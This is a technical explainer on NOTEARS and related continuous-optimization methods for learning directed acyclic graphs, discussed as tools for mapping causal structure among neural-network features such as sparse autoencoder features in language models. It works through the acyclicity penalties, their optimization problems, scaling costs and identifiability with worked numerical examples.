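# Learning directed acyclic graphs from neural network features: NOTEARS-style methods and the acyclicity assumption

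## Features, circuits and directed graphs

NOTEARS is a statistical method that takes a table of measurements and returns a directed graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. *DAGs with NO TEARS* (Zheng, Aragam and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method, which learns the graph by ordinary numerical optimization, with a smooth penalty that rules out cycles. Biologists and psychologists use causal discovery methods like this one when they can measure many variables but cannot see the mechanism connecting them.

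Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks produce their outputs, have begun to apply the same idea to numbers recorded inside a network. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026), for instance, fits a graph of this kind to 64 internal features of a language model. A neural network is an odd subject for such a method, because anyone who has the weights can look up every connection and overwrite any number while the network runs. Researchers who infer the graph from passive recordings instead therefore need to explain why they do so and what its arrows mean.

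### From activations to circuits

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a running sum, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in this way. Two kinds of component read from and add to the residual stream. Attention heads copy information from one token position to a later one. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks work on one position at a time and consist of thousands of simple units called neurons.

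Subject-verb agreement in English gives a small example of a circuit. The correct verb is "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The word just before the verb is "cabinet" in both, so a model has to carry the number of the subject across the words in between. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced how pythia-1b, an open model with 16 layers, does this. Ten neurons at the subject's position, spread over layers 1 to 12, respond strongly to plural nouns, but they respond to singular nouns hardly more than to words that aren't nouns. Yao and colleagues interpret them as plural detectors. One attention head in layer 13 copies the signal to the last word before the verb. There, eight more neurons in layers 14 and 15 shift the probabilities of the verb forms, some toward the correct form and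 some, oddly, away from it.

Yao and colleagues replaced the activations of just 18 of about 131,000 neurons and one of 128 attention heads with their values on the partner sentence ("keys" for "key"). This moved the verb preference 83% as far as changing the subject word itself does. Replacing an activation during a run is an intervention, also known as patching. A circuit is a set of components that produces a particular behavior, together with the connections between them.

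Plural detectors are a lucky case, since many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often work with features, meaning directions in the space of activations that respond to one recognizable property of the input. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a list of activations $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x).$$

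Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, called a feature. $f_i(x)$ measures how active that feature is on input $x$, and training pushes almost all of these numbers to zero. The constant $b$ is an offset, and the error term $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the rewriting does not capture. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used SAEs with 64 times as many features as there were activations to rewrite, and the error term still accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variance.

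They then studied subject-verb agreement in a smaller model, Pythia-70M. Fewer than 100 nodes (features, plus some error terms) accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half. Features do not always have such a clear advantage over neurons. The 18 ordinary neurons in pythia-1b are a counterexample.

### A graph as a set of equations

A directed graph is a set of nodes joined by arrows. It is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, if no path along the arrows returns to its starting node. Connecting such a graph to data requires a rule for how each variable depends on the variables that point to it. The simplest such rule is the linear structural equation model, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus its own noise term.

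Take three variables from the agreement circuit. Let A be the activity of a plural detector at the subject, B the signal that the attention head delivers to the last word, and C the model's preference for "are" over "is". With weights invented for illustration, the model might be

$$A = z_A, \qquad B = 0.8\,A + z_B, \qquad C = 0.5\,B + z_C,$$

where the $z$ terms are independent noise. The weights fit into a square table, the weighted adjacency matrix:

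$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the strength of the arrow from variable $i$ to variable $j$, and a zero means no arrow. So the first row holds the single arrow out of A, and the last column holds the single arrow into C. Raising A by 1 raises C by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A nonzero number in the bottom left corner would add an arrow from C back to A, creating a cycle. The equations allow this. Spirtes and Zhang (2016) note in *Causal discovery and inference* that the graph of a structural equation model may in general have cycles, and that acyclicity is a further restriction.

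The equals signs are a little misleading, because the equations describe what happens when a variable is changed, and changing A changes B, but not the reverse. Spirtes and Zhang write := instead. They also define a direct cause relative to the chosen set of variables. If the table omits B, A becomes a direct cause of C with weight 0.4. In pythia-1b, another head, in layer 15, carries a weaker copy of the number signal. Unless the researcher measures that head too, the graph would need a direct arrow from A to C to represent its contribution, even with B included.

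Noise terms mean something different in a network than in a survey, because a model produces the same activations every time it processes the same sentence. The only randomness is in the choice of sentences. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) fit equations of this form to language models. They describe the noise as linearization error, the gap between what the network computes and the best weighted sum, and do not assume that this gap is independent of the causes.

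Searching through all possible graphs is infeasible for more than a handful of variables. There are 25 DAGs on three nodes and more than three million on six, according to *Computer-Aided Experiment Planning toward Causal Discovery in Neuroscience*, and the number grows faster than exponentially. NOTEARS avoids this search by adjusting the numbers in W directly.

### Different graphs, same data

Suppose that in the example A has variance 1, $z_B$ has variance 0.36 and $z_C$ has variance 0.75. All three variables then have variance 1. A and B correlate at 0.8, B and C at 0.5, and A and C at 0.4. Now turn every arrow around:

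$$C = z'_C, \qquad B = 0.5\,C + z'_B, \qquad A = 0.8\,B + z'_A,$$

with noise variances 1, 0.75 and 0.36. The variances and correlations come out exactly as before. If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), then means, variances and correlations fix the whole distribution, and no quantity of recorded data can separate a network in which the subject's number drives the verb from one in which the verb drives the subject's number.

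Passive data can leave the direction of edges undetermined because different graphs can imply the same conditional independences. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent. In the chain A → B → C, A and C correlate, but once B is known, A carries no further information about C. The same is true of the reversed chain A ← B ← C and the fork A ← B → C. Zhu, Tay and Zhang (2026) explain in their tutorial, *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*, that the collider A → B ← C is not equivalent to these three, because A and C start out independent and become dependent once B is known. Passive data therefore does reveal direction at colliders, and it can also do so when the noise is non-Gaussian.

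*Causal Structure Learning* (Squires and Uhler, 2022) describes these equivalence classes as what can be learned from observational data alone, and interventions as the way to refine them. In the example, a single intervention is enough to distinguish the chain from its reversal. Overwriting B changes C but not A in the chain, and A but not C in the reversed chain.

Even this much presupposes two things about the data. One is causal sufficiency, the assumption that no unmeasured variable influences two or more of the measured ones. This assumption fails easily in a neural network. The ten plural detectors in pythia-1b all respond to the same property of the same word, and Yao and colleagues suspect that the first MLP block constructs the number signal that later components pass on. If the ten neurons are recorded without that block, they will correlate strongly whether or not any of them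 influences another. A method that assumes sufficiency can explain those correlations only by drawing arrows between the neurons.

The other presupposition is faithfulness, which requires that every independence in the data reflect the graph. It fails when effects cancel out. Some of the readout neurons in pythia-1b push toward the correct verb and others push against it. If the two pushes were exactly equal, the subject's number and the verb preference would look unrelated, even though arrows led from one to the other. They are not equal, since the model gets its verbs right. Spirtes and Zhang argue that exact cancellation is improbable, since it has probability zero if the strengths of the arrows are drawn from a smooth distribution. Training does not draw weights at random, so the argument applies only loosely to networks. However, Zheng and colleagues cite earlier proofs that a least-squares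 score like theirs can recover the true DAG without faithfulness, under other conditions.

Most papers score a learned graph against a known true graph using the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of edges to add, delete or reverse to make the two match. If the truth is A → B → C and the method returns the fork A ← B → C, the SHD is 1. If it returns the complete reversal, A ← B ← C, the SHD is only 2, even though every direction is wrong. An SHD is therefore hard to interpret without a breakdown into missing, spurious and reversed edges.

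### Why learn the graph from recordings

Since researchers can intervene on a network at will, the obvious way to draw its graph is to test each edge. Marks and colleagues use pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They record a node's activation on the plural input, insert it into a run on the singular input, and measure how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" changes. Doing this exactly takes a separate run for every candidate. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that ACDC, a search method that removes edges one by one and keeps those that matter, needs one pass through the model per candidate edge.

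SAE features produce too many candidate edges to test one by one. The SAEs that Yin and colleagues use for GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, have 32,768 features per layer, which makes over a billion possible edges between two neighboring layers. Yin and colleagues instead run the model once on each of 8,551 sentences, save the activations, and use a regression to select the edges. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs, to train dictionaries of up to 30 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only about a hundred of these features are active at any one token position, but the graph for a short prompt can still have millions of edges.

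The argument about compute is weaker than it looks from these numbers, because researchers don't have to test every arrow exactly. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all nodes at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass. Yin and colleagues reply that these estimates still require a backward pass for every input, whereas recording does not.

Recording is also convenient because it doesn't require matched pairs of inputs. Most patching methods need pairs that differ in just the right respect, and Seth and colleagues call constructing them the practical bottleneck for new tasks. Such pairs are easy to make for agreement, where adding an "s" is enough, but it is much less clear what the matched partner of an arbitrary exam question would be.

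### Three meanings of "edge"

Papers on circuits draw arrows between components and call them edges, but they do not all mean the same thing.

An edge can be a wire, meaning a path in the architecture from one component's output to another's input. Every layer reads from the residual stream, so each of the ten plural detectors in pythia-1b has a wire to every attention head in every later layer. The architecture fixes the direction of each wire, and finding the wire requires no data. But most wires make no difference to a given behavior. For example, only two heads in the model contribute noticeably to agreement by the end of training.

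An edge can also represent an effect under intervention, meaning that changing the component at its tail changes the component at its head. People usually mean this when they say that one feature drives another. The edges that Ameisen and colleagues use fall between a wire and an effect. The researchers work in a simplified stand-in for the model, with attention patterns frozen, and compute each edge by multiplying a feature's activation by the weight that connects it to a later feature. They then check the results with perturbation experiments on the real model.

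Finally, an edge can be a statistical dependence between two quantities that vary together in the recordings. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) builds graphs from what tends to co-occur when a given SAE feature is active, using one layer of GPT-2 small with 24,576 features. It also tries a directed version, with edge directions taken from a frequency-based proxy for causal order, so a directed edge need not be based on a connection in the network or on an experiment.

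Two features can have one kind of edge between them without another. The activations of two plural detectors in the same MLP block rise and fall together, but there is no connection between the detectors because neurons in one block do not take input from each other. If every recorded sentence has a plural subject, a detector's activation may barely vary and show little dependence on anything, even though patching it would still shift the verb prediction.

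A method like NOTEARS starts from dependences and returns arrows that are easy to read as causal effects. Yin and colleagues call their result a "dependency skeleton" and warn against taking its weights as exact causal effects. They take the direction of every arrow from the model's computation order.

Whether the stronger reading is ever justified depends on whether the method can find the arrows, including their directions, from recordings alone, and on whether a graph without cycles is the right object in the first place. Answering one of these questions does not settle the other. When a transformer passes once over a fixed sentence, no later layer can influence an earlier one, so the computation has no cycles. Even so, a chain through its layers and the same chain reversed may fit the recordings equally well. In a network that runs the same layer several times, feature A can influence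 feature C on one pass, and C can influence A on the next. Interventions could confirm both arrows, but a graph with a single node for each feature would still contain a cycle.

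## How NOTEARS turns acyclicity into a smooth constraint

The most direct way to find a DAG is to score every candidate graph against the data and keep the best one, but ten nodes already give about $4 \times 10^{18}$ candidates. The problem is also NP-hard, as Zheng and colleagues note, so probably no method can solve every case quickly. Exact solvers handle only a few dozen nodes. Some methods search over orderings of the variables, because arrows that only go from earlier variables to later ones cannot form a cycle, but 64 variables have about $10^{89}$ orderings. Greedy methods reach thousands of nodes by changing one edge at a time and checking after each change that no cycle has appeared.

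To adjust all the entries of W together instead, NOTEARS needs a function h(W) that is zero exactly when the graph has no cycles, grows as cycles get stronger, and has a gradient that is quick to compute.

### Counting closed walks

A directed graph can be written as a matrix B of zeros and ones, where a one in row i and column j marks an arrow from i to j. The entry in row i and column j of $B^k$ is the number of ways to get from i to j in k steps along the arrows. The diagonal entries of $B^k$ therefore count closed walks, which end where they began, and their sum is the trace, $\mathrm{tr}(B^k)$. The graph is acyclic exactly when this trace is zero for every $k \geq 1$.

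Adding up the traces as they stand causes numerical trouble. In a graph on 64 nodes with every possible arrow, the entries of $B^{64}$ exceed $10^{113}$, and if the sum runs over all k, it is infinite for any graph with a cycle. Dividing the k-th term by k! fixes both problems, and the sum becomes the matrix exponential:

$$\mathrm{tr}(e^B) = d + \mathrm{tr}(B) + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(B^2)}{2!} + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(B^3)}{3!} + \dots$$

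Here d is the number of nodes. Subtracting it leaves only the closed walks.

Real weights can be negative, and then cycles can cancel. A two-node cycle with weights 0.8 and −0.5 would contribute about −0.39 to the total, which could hide a positive contribution from a cycle elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues therefore square every entry of W first, an operation written $W \circ W$:

$$h(W) = \mathrm{tr}(e^{W \circ W}) - d = \sum_{k \ge 1} \frac{\mathrm{tr}\big((W \circ W)^k\big)}{k!}$$

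Each closed walk now adds the product of the squared weights along it, divided by k!. No term is negative, so the total is zero only if there are no closed walks at all. The gradient also has a simple form:

$$\nabla h(W) = (e^{W \circ W})^{T} \circ 2W$$

The derivative of h with respect to the weight of an edge from i to j is twice that weight times a sum over all walks from j back to i. It is zero if the edge is absent or if no walk leads back. In *DAGMA*, Bello, Aragam and Ravikumar (2022) compare h to the penalties that shrink all the weights in a regression, except that h shrinks only the weights of edges that lie on a cycle.

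### A cycle between two nodes

Suppose the plural detector A and the attention signal B from the agreement circuit have variances 1 and 1.6 and covariance 0.8 (invented numbers again). The best linear prediction of B from A has weight 0.8, and that of A from B has weight 0.8/1.6 = 0.5. Least squares with no constraint keeps both arrows, because each variable helps to predict the other. Half the summed squared error is 0.78 for the cycle, 0.98 for A → B alone and 1.10 for B → A alone. Ng, Ghassami and Zhang (2020) proved in *On the Role of Sparsity and DAG Constraints for Learning Linear DAGs* that unconstrained least squares returns a cycle in this two-variable setting whenever one variable drives the other and the noise variances are equal.

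Squaring the weights gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.8 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W \circ W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.64 \\ 0.25 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A round trip has strength 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.16. It can start at either node, so the two-step term is 2 × 0.16/2! = 0.16. The four-step term adds only about 0.002, and the whole series sums to

$$h(W) = 2\cosh(0.4) - 2 \approx 0.162.$$

The gradient is about 0.41 on the stronger arrow, A → B, and about 0.66 on the weaker one, B → A. It is larger on the weaker arrow because taking a fixed amount off the smaller weight reduces the product of the two weights by a larger share. Gradient descent on h alone, in tiny steps, would reduce both squared weights at the same rate until the weaker arrow disappeared and the stronger one was at about 0.62. Least squares would then bring it back to 0.8. Deleting either arrow makes h exactly zero, so h alone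 can't determine which of the two DAGs is better. Bello and colleagues describe the same behavior for their own penalty. The larger weight survives, so the score has to guide the search to the region where the correct arrow has the larger weight.

The units of measurement affect which weight is larger. Rescaling B to variance 1 makes both weights 0.63, and neither the fit nor the penalty then favors a direction.

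### The objective and the loop

The score that NOTEARS minimizes has two terms. Let X be the table of recordings, with n rows (inputs) and d columns (variables). The score is

$$F(W) = \frac{1}{2n}\|X - XW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|_1.$$

The first term is the squared error from predicting each column as a weighted sum of the columns. The second, the L1 penalty, sums the absolute values of the weights and drives many of them to zero. NOTEARS minimizes F subject to h(W) = 0. The constraint also keeps a variable from predicting itself perfectly, because an arrow from a node to itself is a closed walk of one step.

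Standard optimizers work best without constraints, so Zheng and colleagues use the augmented Lagrangian method, which moves the constraint into the objective:

$$L(W) = F(W) + \alpha\, h(W) + \frac{\rho}{2}\, h(W)^2$$

The multipliers α and ρ set the price of a cycle. The algorithm raises that price step by step:

1. Minimize L over W, starting from the current W. Increase ρ and repeat until h(W) has dropped below a set fraction of its previous value.
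2. Add ρh(W) to α.
3. Go back to step 1 unless h(W) is below a tolerance of about $10^{-8}$.
4. Set every weight whose absolute value is below a threshold to zero.

Fewer than ten rounds are usually enough. Zheng and colleagues implemented the program in about 50 lines of Python. For step 1 they used a quasi-Newton method, which estimates the curvature of the objective from recent gradients. It takes fewer steps than plain gradient descent, so it computes fewer matrix exponentials.

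The tolerance is strict for short cycles. In the two-variable example, $h < 10^{-8}$ forces the weight of the reverse arrow below about 0.000125. The tolerance is much looser for long cycles, because the factor $1/k!$ shrinks the contribution of a cycle of length $k$. Bello and colleagues point out that a ring of 13 nodes with every weight equal to 1 has an $h$ of around $10^{-9}$ and would pass as acyclic. With weights of 0.5, a ring of eight nodes would also pass.

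Thresholding normally removes the cycles that the tolerance allows, but it would not break these rings, because their weights exceed the common threshold of 0.3. Zheng and colleagues call their fixed threshold suboptimal and would prefer one chosen from the data. The choice matters for network features because the size of a weight depends on the scale of the activations, so 0.3 may be a large effect for one pair of features and a negligible one for another.

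### Why the search never quite reaches a DAG

The squaring that prevents cancellation has a drawback. Wei, Gao and Yu (2020) observed in *DAGs with No Fears* that the gradient of h is zero at every DAG. This follows from the formula above because no arrow in a DAG has a directed path back to its start. Constrained optimization normally ends where the slope of the score and the slope of the constraint balance (the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker, or KKT, conditions). A constraint with zero slope cannot balance the score, so the conditions fail unless the best unconstrained fit is already acyclic.

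In the two-variable example, W starts at the DAG A → B, with weight 0.8 forward and 0 back. At that point, increasing the reverse weight lowers the squared error at a rate of 0.8, while the derivative of h is zero. So whatever the multipliers are, the minimum of L lies at a small positive reverse weight. Without the L1 term, that weight is roughly $0.8/(1.28\,(\alpha + \rho h))$. Reducing it to 0.000125 requires $\alpha + \rho h$ to be about 5,000, and no finite value reduces it to zero. Wei and colleagues use this result to explain why NOTEARS did not reach an exactly acyclic solution even with ρ around $10^{16}$.

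Zheng and colleagues chose the augmented Lagrangian because, under standard conditions, it converges without ρ going to infinity. Ng, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Convergence of Continuous Constrained Optimization for Structure Learning* that those conditions fail for both the linear method and its neural-network version. In their runs on ten-node graphs, ρ kept growing just as it does in the simpler quadratic penalty method, which drops the α term.

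The same paper by Ng, Lachapelle and colleagues also proves that, under mild conditions, the quadratic penalty method converges to a DAG as ρ goes to infinity. This DAG is not guaranteed to be the true one or even the best-scoring one. The method cannot get stuck at a cyclic graph where the penalty is flat, because the gradient of h vanishes only at DAGs. In the paper's experiments, a threshold of 0.05 was enough to turn the near-DAG into a DAG, and the usual threshold of 0.3 mainly reduced false edges.

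Large values of ρ also make the objective hard to minimize, because its surface becomes a long, narrow valley in which gradient steps zigzag. On linear data with 100 nodes, gradient descent with momentum failed when ρ reached $10^7$, and Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a related method, failed at $10^6$. The quasi-Newton method that Zheng and colleagues chose for its speed worked best in the linear case. For the neural-network version, Adam, the usual optimizer in deep learning, worked slightly better.

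Wei and colleagues proposed replacing the squared weights in h with absolute values. In the example, h then rises at a rate of 0.8 as the reverse arrow's weight grows from zero, and any α above 1 keeps that weight at exactly zero. They proved that every local minimum of this version satisfies the KKT conditions and that, for a convex score such as least squares, every point satisfying those conditions is a local minimum. They also devised a local search that breaks cycles by forbidding edges, lifts unnecessary bans, and tries reversing edges. The absolute-value version did not give the best accuracy by itself, but the local search improved the output of every method they combined it with.

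#### Local minima

Local optima are a bigger problem than achieving exact acyclicity. The set of DAGs is not convex, so an optimizer can stop at a graph that no small change improves, even though a very different graph fits better.

In the absolute-value version of the example, both A → B and B → A are local minima when α is above 1.6, although B → A fits worse. A search that starts near B → A with α = 2 stays there. If α instead rises slowly from zero, the search starts at the cycle, and the weight on B → A shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.3 at α = 0.5 and to zero at α = 1, leaving the better DAG, A → B. *MARCEDES* (2026), a method for non-Gaussian data, raises its penalty gradually so that the search can pass through cyclic graphs before it settles near a DAG.

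It is less clear how often local minima worsen the result. Zheng and colleagues compared NOTEARS with an exact solver on ten-node graphs. On one type of random graph, with 1,000 samples and no L1 penalty, NOTEARS scored 5.02 against an optimum of 4.97. On a denser type with a strong L1 penalty, it scored 19.70 against 17.56, and more than half of that gap came from thresholding. Zheng and colleagues saw these results as encouraging evidence that non-convexity is a minor issue in practice, but warned that the problem gets harder as graphs grow.

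*Mapping and Advancing the Scalability-Accuracy Frontier of Nonlinear Causal Discovery* (2026) tested whether the equations learned by differentiable methods could at least pick out the true DAG from among 1,000 random ones. None of the methods reliably ranked it first, whereas a score built from splines (smooth piecewise curves) consistently did. The paper attributes this failure to the differentiable methods getting stuck in poor local optima, where the graph and the equations are both wrong.

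The solver may not find the best graph, which also limits how far statistical theorems apply to its output. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026), for example, proves results for any exact acyclicity penalty, including a guarantee about all global minimizers under infinite data. NOTEARS returns a stationary point, and users usually cannot check whether it is a global minimizer.

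### From linear equations to small neural networks

Features in a network often combine nonlinearly. An SAE feature, for instance, typically stays at zero until its input passes a threshold. Nonlinear equations don't have a single weight per arrow, so there is no obvious W to put into h.

Zheng, Dan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Sparse Nonparametric DAGs*, solved this by measuring how much the equation for variable j changes when variable k changes. If $f_j$ is the function that predicts variable j, they define

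$$W_{kj} = \|\partial_k f_j\|,$$

the overall size of the derivative of $f_j$ with respect to variable k. It is zero exactly when $f_j$ ignores k, and for linear equations it reduces to the absolute value of the ordinary weight. The penalty h then works as before.

In their best-known version, NOTEARS-MLP, each $f_j$ is a small neural network that takes all the variables as inputs. Computing its derivatives everywhere would take a lot of computation, so the method uses only the first-layer weights. The weights that connect input k to the first layer of network j form a column, and the length of that column is used as $W_{kj}$. If the column is zero, the network cannot use input k. Zheng, Dan and colleagues proved that any such network that does not depend on input k can be rewritten with a zero column, so requiring a zero column does not further limit the functions it can represent.

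In the experiments, each network had one hidden layer of ten units, and the graphs had 10 to 40 nodes. A run at 40 nodes took under five minutes on average. Because a column's length is never negative, the learned graph does not distinguish a feature that excites another from one that suppresses it, which is a drawback for interpretability work. The length is also a poor measure of effect size, since later weights in the network can amplify or shrink the signal.

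### Other scores and other penalties

GOLEM, the method of Ng, Ghassami and Zhang, removes the hard constraint. They traced the need for it to least squares, which amounts to d separate regressions with nothing to coordinate them. The Gaussian likelihood contains an extra term that links the regressions. When all noise variances are equal, GOLEM minimizes

$$\frac{d}{2}\log\|X - XW\|^2 - \log|\det(I - W)| + \lambda_1\|W\|_1 + \lambda_2 h(W)$$

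with fixed $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, so there is no multiplier to drive to infinity. For any DAG the determinant is 1 and its logarithm is zero. In the two-variable cycle it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, which adds 0.51 to the objective. If the weights had opposite signs, however, the determinant would be 1.4 and the cycle would earn a discount of 0.34. The extra term therefore does not replace h. Ng, Ghassami and Zhang proved that with unlimited data and under mild assumptions, the likelihood with soft sparsity and acyclicity penalties leads to a DAG equivalent to the true one, in the sense that the two can generate overlapping sets of distributions.

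On finite data the result may still contain weak cycles, so GOLEM deletes the weakest edges until no cycles remain. The version that allows unequal noise variances easily gets stuck in local optima, so Ng, Ghassami and Zhang start it from the solution of the equal-variance version.

DAGMA keeps the squared weights but replaces the exponential with a log-determinant:

$$h_s(W) = -\log\det(sI - W \circ W) + d\log s$$

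This works as long as every eigenvalue of $W \circ W$ is smaller than s in absolute value. For s = 1, a closed walk of k steps has weight 1/k in this sum instead of 1/k!, which makes the penalty for long cycles much larger. For the ring of eight nodes with weights of 0.5, the penalty is about $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$, compared with about $3 \times 10^{-9}$ under the exponential. In the two-node example, the penalty is 0.174, with gradients of 0.48 and 0.76, similar to before.

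Bello and colleagues also changed the optimization loop by shrinking the weight on the score from 1 toward zero instead of increasing the penalty on cycles. At each stage they solve an unconstrained problem, starting from the previous solution. In the limit, the result is guaranteed to be a DAG.

If an optimization step is too large, it violates the condition on the eigenvalues and leaves the region where the logarithm exists, so the optimizer has to go back and use a smaller step. *Coarse-to-Fine Learning of Dynamic Causal Structures* (2026) avoids this by dividing $W \circ W$ by its largest column sum before computing the determinant, which leaves the pattern of arrows unchanged.

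*Smooth, Sparse, and Stable* (2026) identifies a further problem that squaring causes near zero. When both weights in a two-node cycle are 0.1, the gradient of h is only about 0.002, while an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1 has a gradient of constant magnitude 0.1, so the L1 penalty determines which edges remain.

Rey, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Non-Negativity in DAG Structure Learning*, avoid squaring the weights by assuming that none are negative. Cycles then cannot cancel each other out, the log-determinant applies to W directly, and its gradient does not vanish at DAGs. For their method, NOMAD, they proved that with infinite data and noise variances known up to a common scale, the true DAG is the unique minimizer of the penalized objective. They also proved that gradient steps converge to it from a close enough starting point. This is the strongest such guarantee among these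 methods, but it does not ensure that the search gets that close, and Rey and colleagues write that general recovery guarantees "remain elusive". *Concomitant DAG Learning* (2026) also presents non-negativity as a simple way to avoid the vanishing gradient.

The assumption that all weights are positive is a poor fit for neural networks. The readout neurons in pythia-1b have both positive and negative effects, so a graph restricted to positive weights would have to omit or misrepresent part of the agreement circuit.

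### What 64 features cost, and what 30,000 cost

Computing a matrix exponential, a determinant or an inverse takes time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes. NOTEARS, GOLEM and DAGMA all scale this way, but their running times differed greatly when Rey and colleagues tested them on simulated graphs with 100 nodes and 1,000 samples.

| Method | Equations | Treatment of cycles | Largest graph in its original tests | Mean time at 100 nodes |
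|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOTEARS | linear | hard constraint, exponential | 100 nodes | 58 minutes |
| NOTEARS-MLP | small neural networks | hard constraint, exponential | 40 nodes | not timed |
| GOLEM (equal variances) | linear | soft penalty, exponential | 3,200 nodes | 4.6 minutes |
| DAGMA | linear or nonlinear | log-determinant, shrinking score | 1,000 nodes | 31 seconds |

Bello and colleagues found the log-determinant about ten times faster to compute than the exponential. The rest of DAGMA's speedup over NOTEARS must come from the optimization, for example the number of steps.

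All of the linear methods can handle 64 features, the number in *Causal Concept Graphs*. Evaluating the penalty takes on the order of 64³, or about 262,000, operations, which a laptop can do in milliseconds. There are 4,032 possible arrows, so a few thousand recordings can constrain the weights reasonably well.

An SAE dictionary for one layer of GPT-2 small has about 30,000 features. At that size, each evaluation of the constraint takes roughly 100 million times as much computation as with 64 features. W has 900 million entries and fills 7.2 gigabytes in double precision. The matrix exponential needs another 7.2 gigabytes because it is generally dense even when W is sparse. GOLEM took 12.4 hours for 3,200 nodes, the largest graph in the table, on one V100, a 2017 GPU. If its time grows with the cube of the number of nodes, 30,000 nodes would take about 14 months on the same GPU. Newer or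 additional hardware would shorten this considerably, so the computing requirements alone do not rule out a graph of this size.

The quality of the solution may be a harder limit. Ng, Ghassami and Zhang ran NOTEARS on up to 1,600 nodes and found that its accuracy fell as the graphs grew, which they attributed to the hard constraint. *Efficient Differentiable Causal Discovery via Reliable Super-Structure Learning* (2026) reports that differentiable methods often fail to converge to meaningful solutions at large scale. The number of weights grows with the square of the number of variables, and the penalty is a high-degree polynomial in those weights. Data are also limited. Estimating 900 million weights from the 8,551 sentences that Yin and colleagues recorded would be feasible only if nearly all the weights were zero.

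A penalty that is faster to compute could make larger graphs feasible. *Efficient and Scalable Structure Learning for Bayesian Networks* (2020) proposes one that avoids the matrix exponential's cubic time and dense storage. A graph is acyclic exactly when the largest eigenvalue of $W \circ W$ is zero, but even approximating that eigenvalue takes time quadratic in the number of nodes, so the method uses an upper bound on it.

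*Relaxed Sparsest-Permutation Formulation for Causal Discovery at Scale* (2026) avoids the penalty by working with orderings of the variables. It is intended for genomics and similar fields, where datasets now contain tens of thousands of variables.

A transformer's layers already supply much of the ordering. If a researcher fixes at zero all weights from later layers to earlier ones and all weights between features in the same layer, W cannot contain a cycle and h is always zero. Least squares then splits into one ordinary regression per feature, and these can run in parallel. Yin and colleagues do this, which is why they can work with full SAE dictionaries. The acyclicity penalty is needed only when the researcher does not know the order of the variables or chooses not to use it.

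## What mathematics guarantees about recovering direction

The acyclicity penalty restricts the search to DAGs, but it can't determine which DAG is correct. For example, h is zero for both A → B and B → A. A graph is identifiable if, under stated assumptions, no other graph could have produced the same distribution of data. Enough data will determine the direction of every arrow if the graph is identifiable, but otherwise some directions will remain unknown however much data there is.

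Whether a graph is identifiable depends on assumptions about the noise terms and the form of the equations. Harada and Fujisawa (2020) point out in *Estimation of Structural Causal Model via Sparsely Mixing Independent Component Analysis* that NOTEARS assumes only that the noise terms are independent, although a linear model needs a further condition to be identifiable. NOTEARS still returns a direction for every arrow, and a case with two variables shows where that direction comes from.

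### Least squares and the lower-variance variable

In the graph A → B, nothing predicts A, so all of A's variance counts as error. B adds only the part of its variance that A leaves unexplained. If r is the correlation between the two, the squared errors per sample are

$$\text{cost}(A \to B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + (1-r^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(B),$$

$$\text{cost}(B \to A) = \mathrm{Var}(B) + (1-r^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(A).$$

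The difference is $r^2\,(\mathrm{Var}(A) - \mathrm{Var}(B))$. Least squares therefore draws the arrow from the variable with the lower variance to the one with the higher variance, whichever of them is really the cause. (NOTEARS halves these costs, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

Suppose A causes B through B = 0.5A + e, with Var(A) = 1 and Var(e) = 0.25. Then Var(B) = 0.5 and the squared correlation between A and B is 0.5. The least-squares loss is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 for the true arrow, A → B, and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 for the false one, so NOTEARS reverses the arrow. If B's values are doubled, NOTEARS recovers the true direction. If each variable is divided by its standard deviation, the two directions tie.

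| Scale | Var(A) | Var(B) | Cost of A → B (true) | Cost of B → A (false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| B doubled | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| both standardized | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The L1 penalty makes no difference here, even though the false arrow needs a weight of 1.0 and the true one only 0.5. If c is the covariance of A and B, the best score for either arrow is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)\big) - \frac{(|c|-\lambda)^2}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{source})}$$

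as long as λ is smaller than |c|. The source with the lower variance always has the better score. Once λ reaches |c|, both arrows disappear together.

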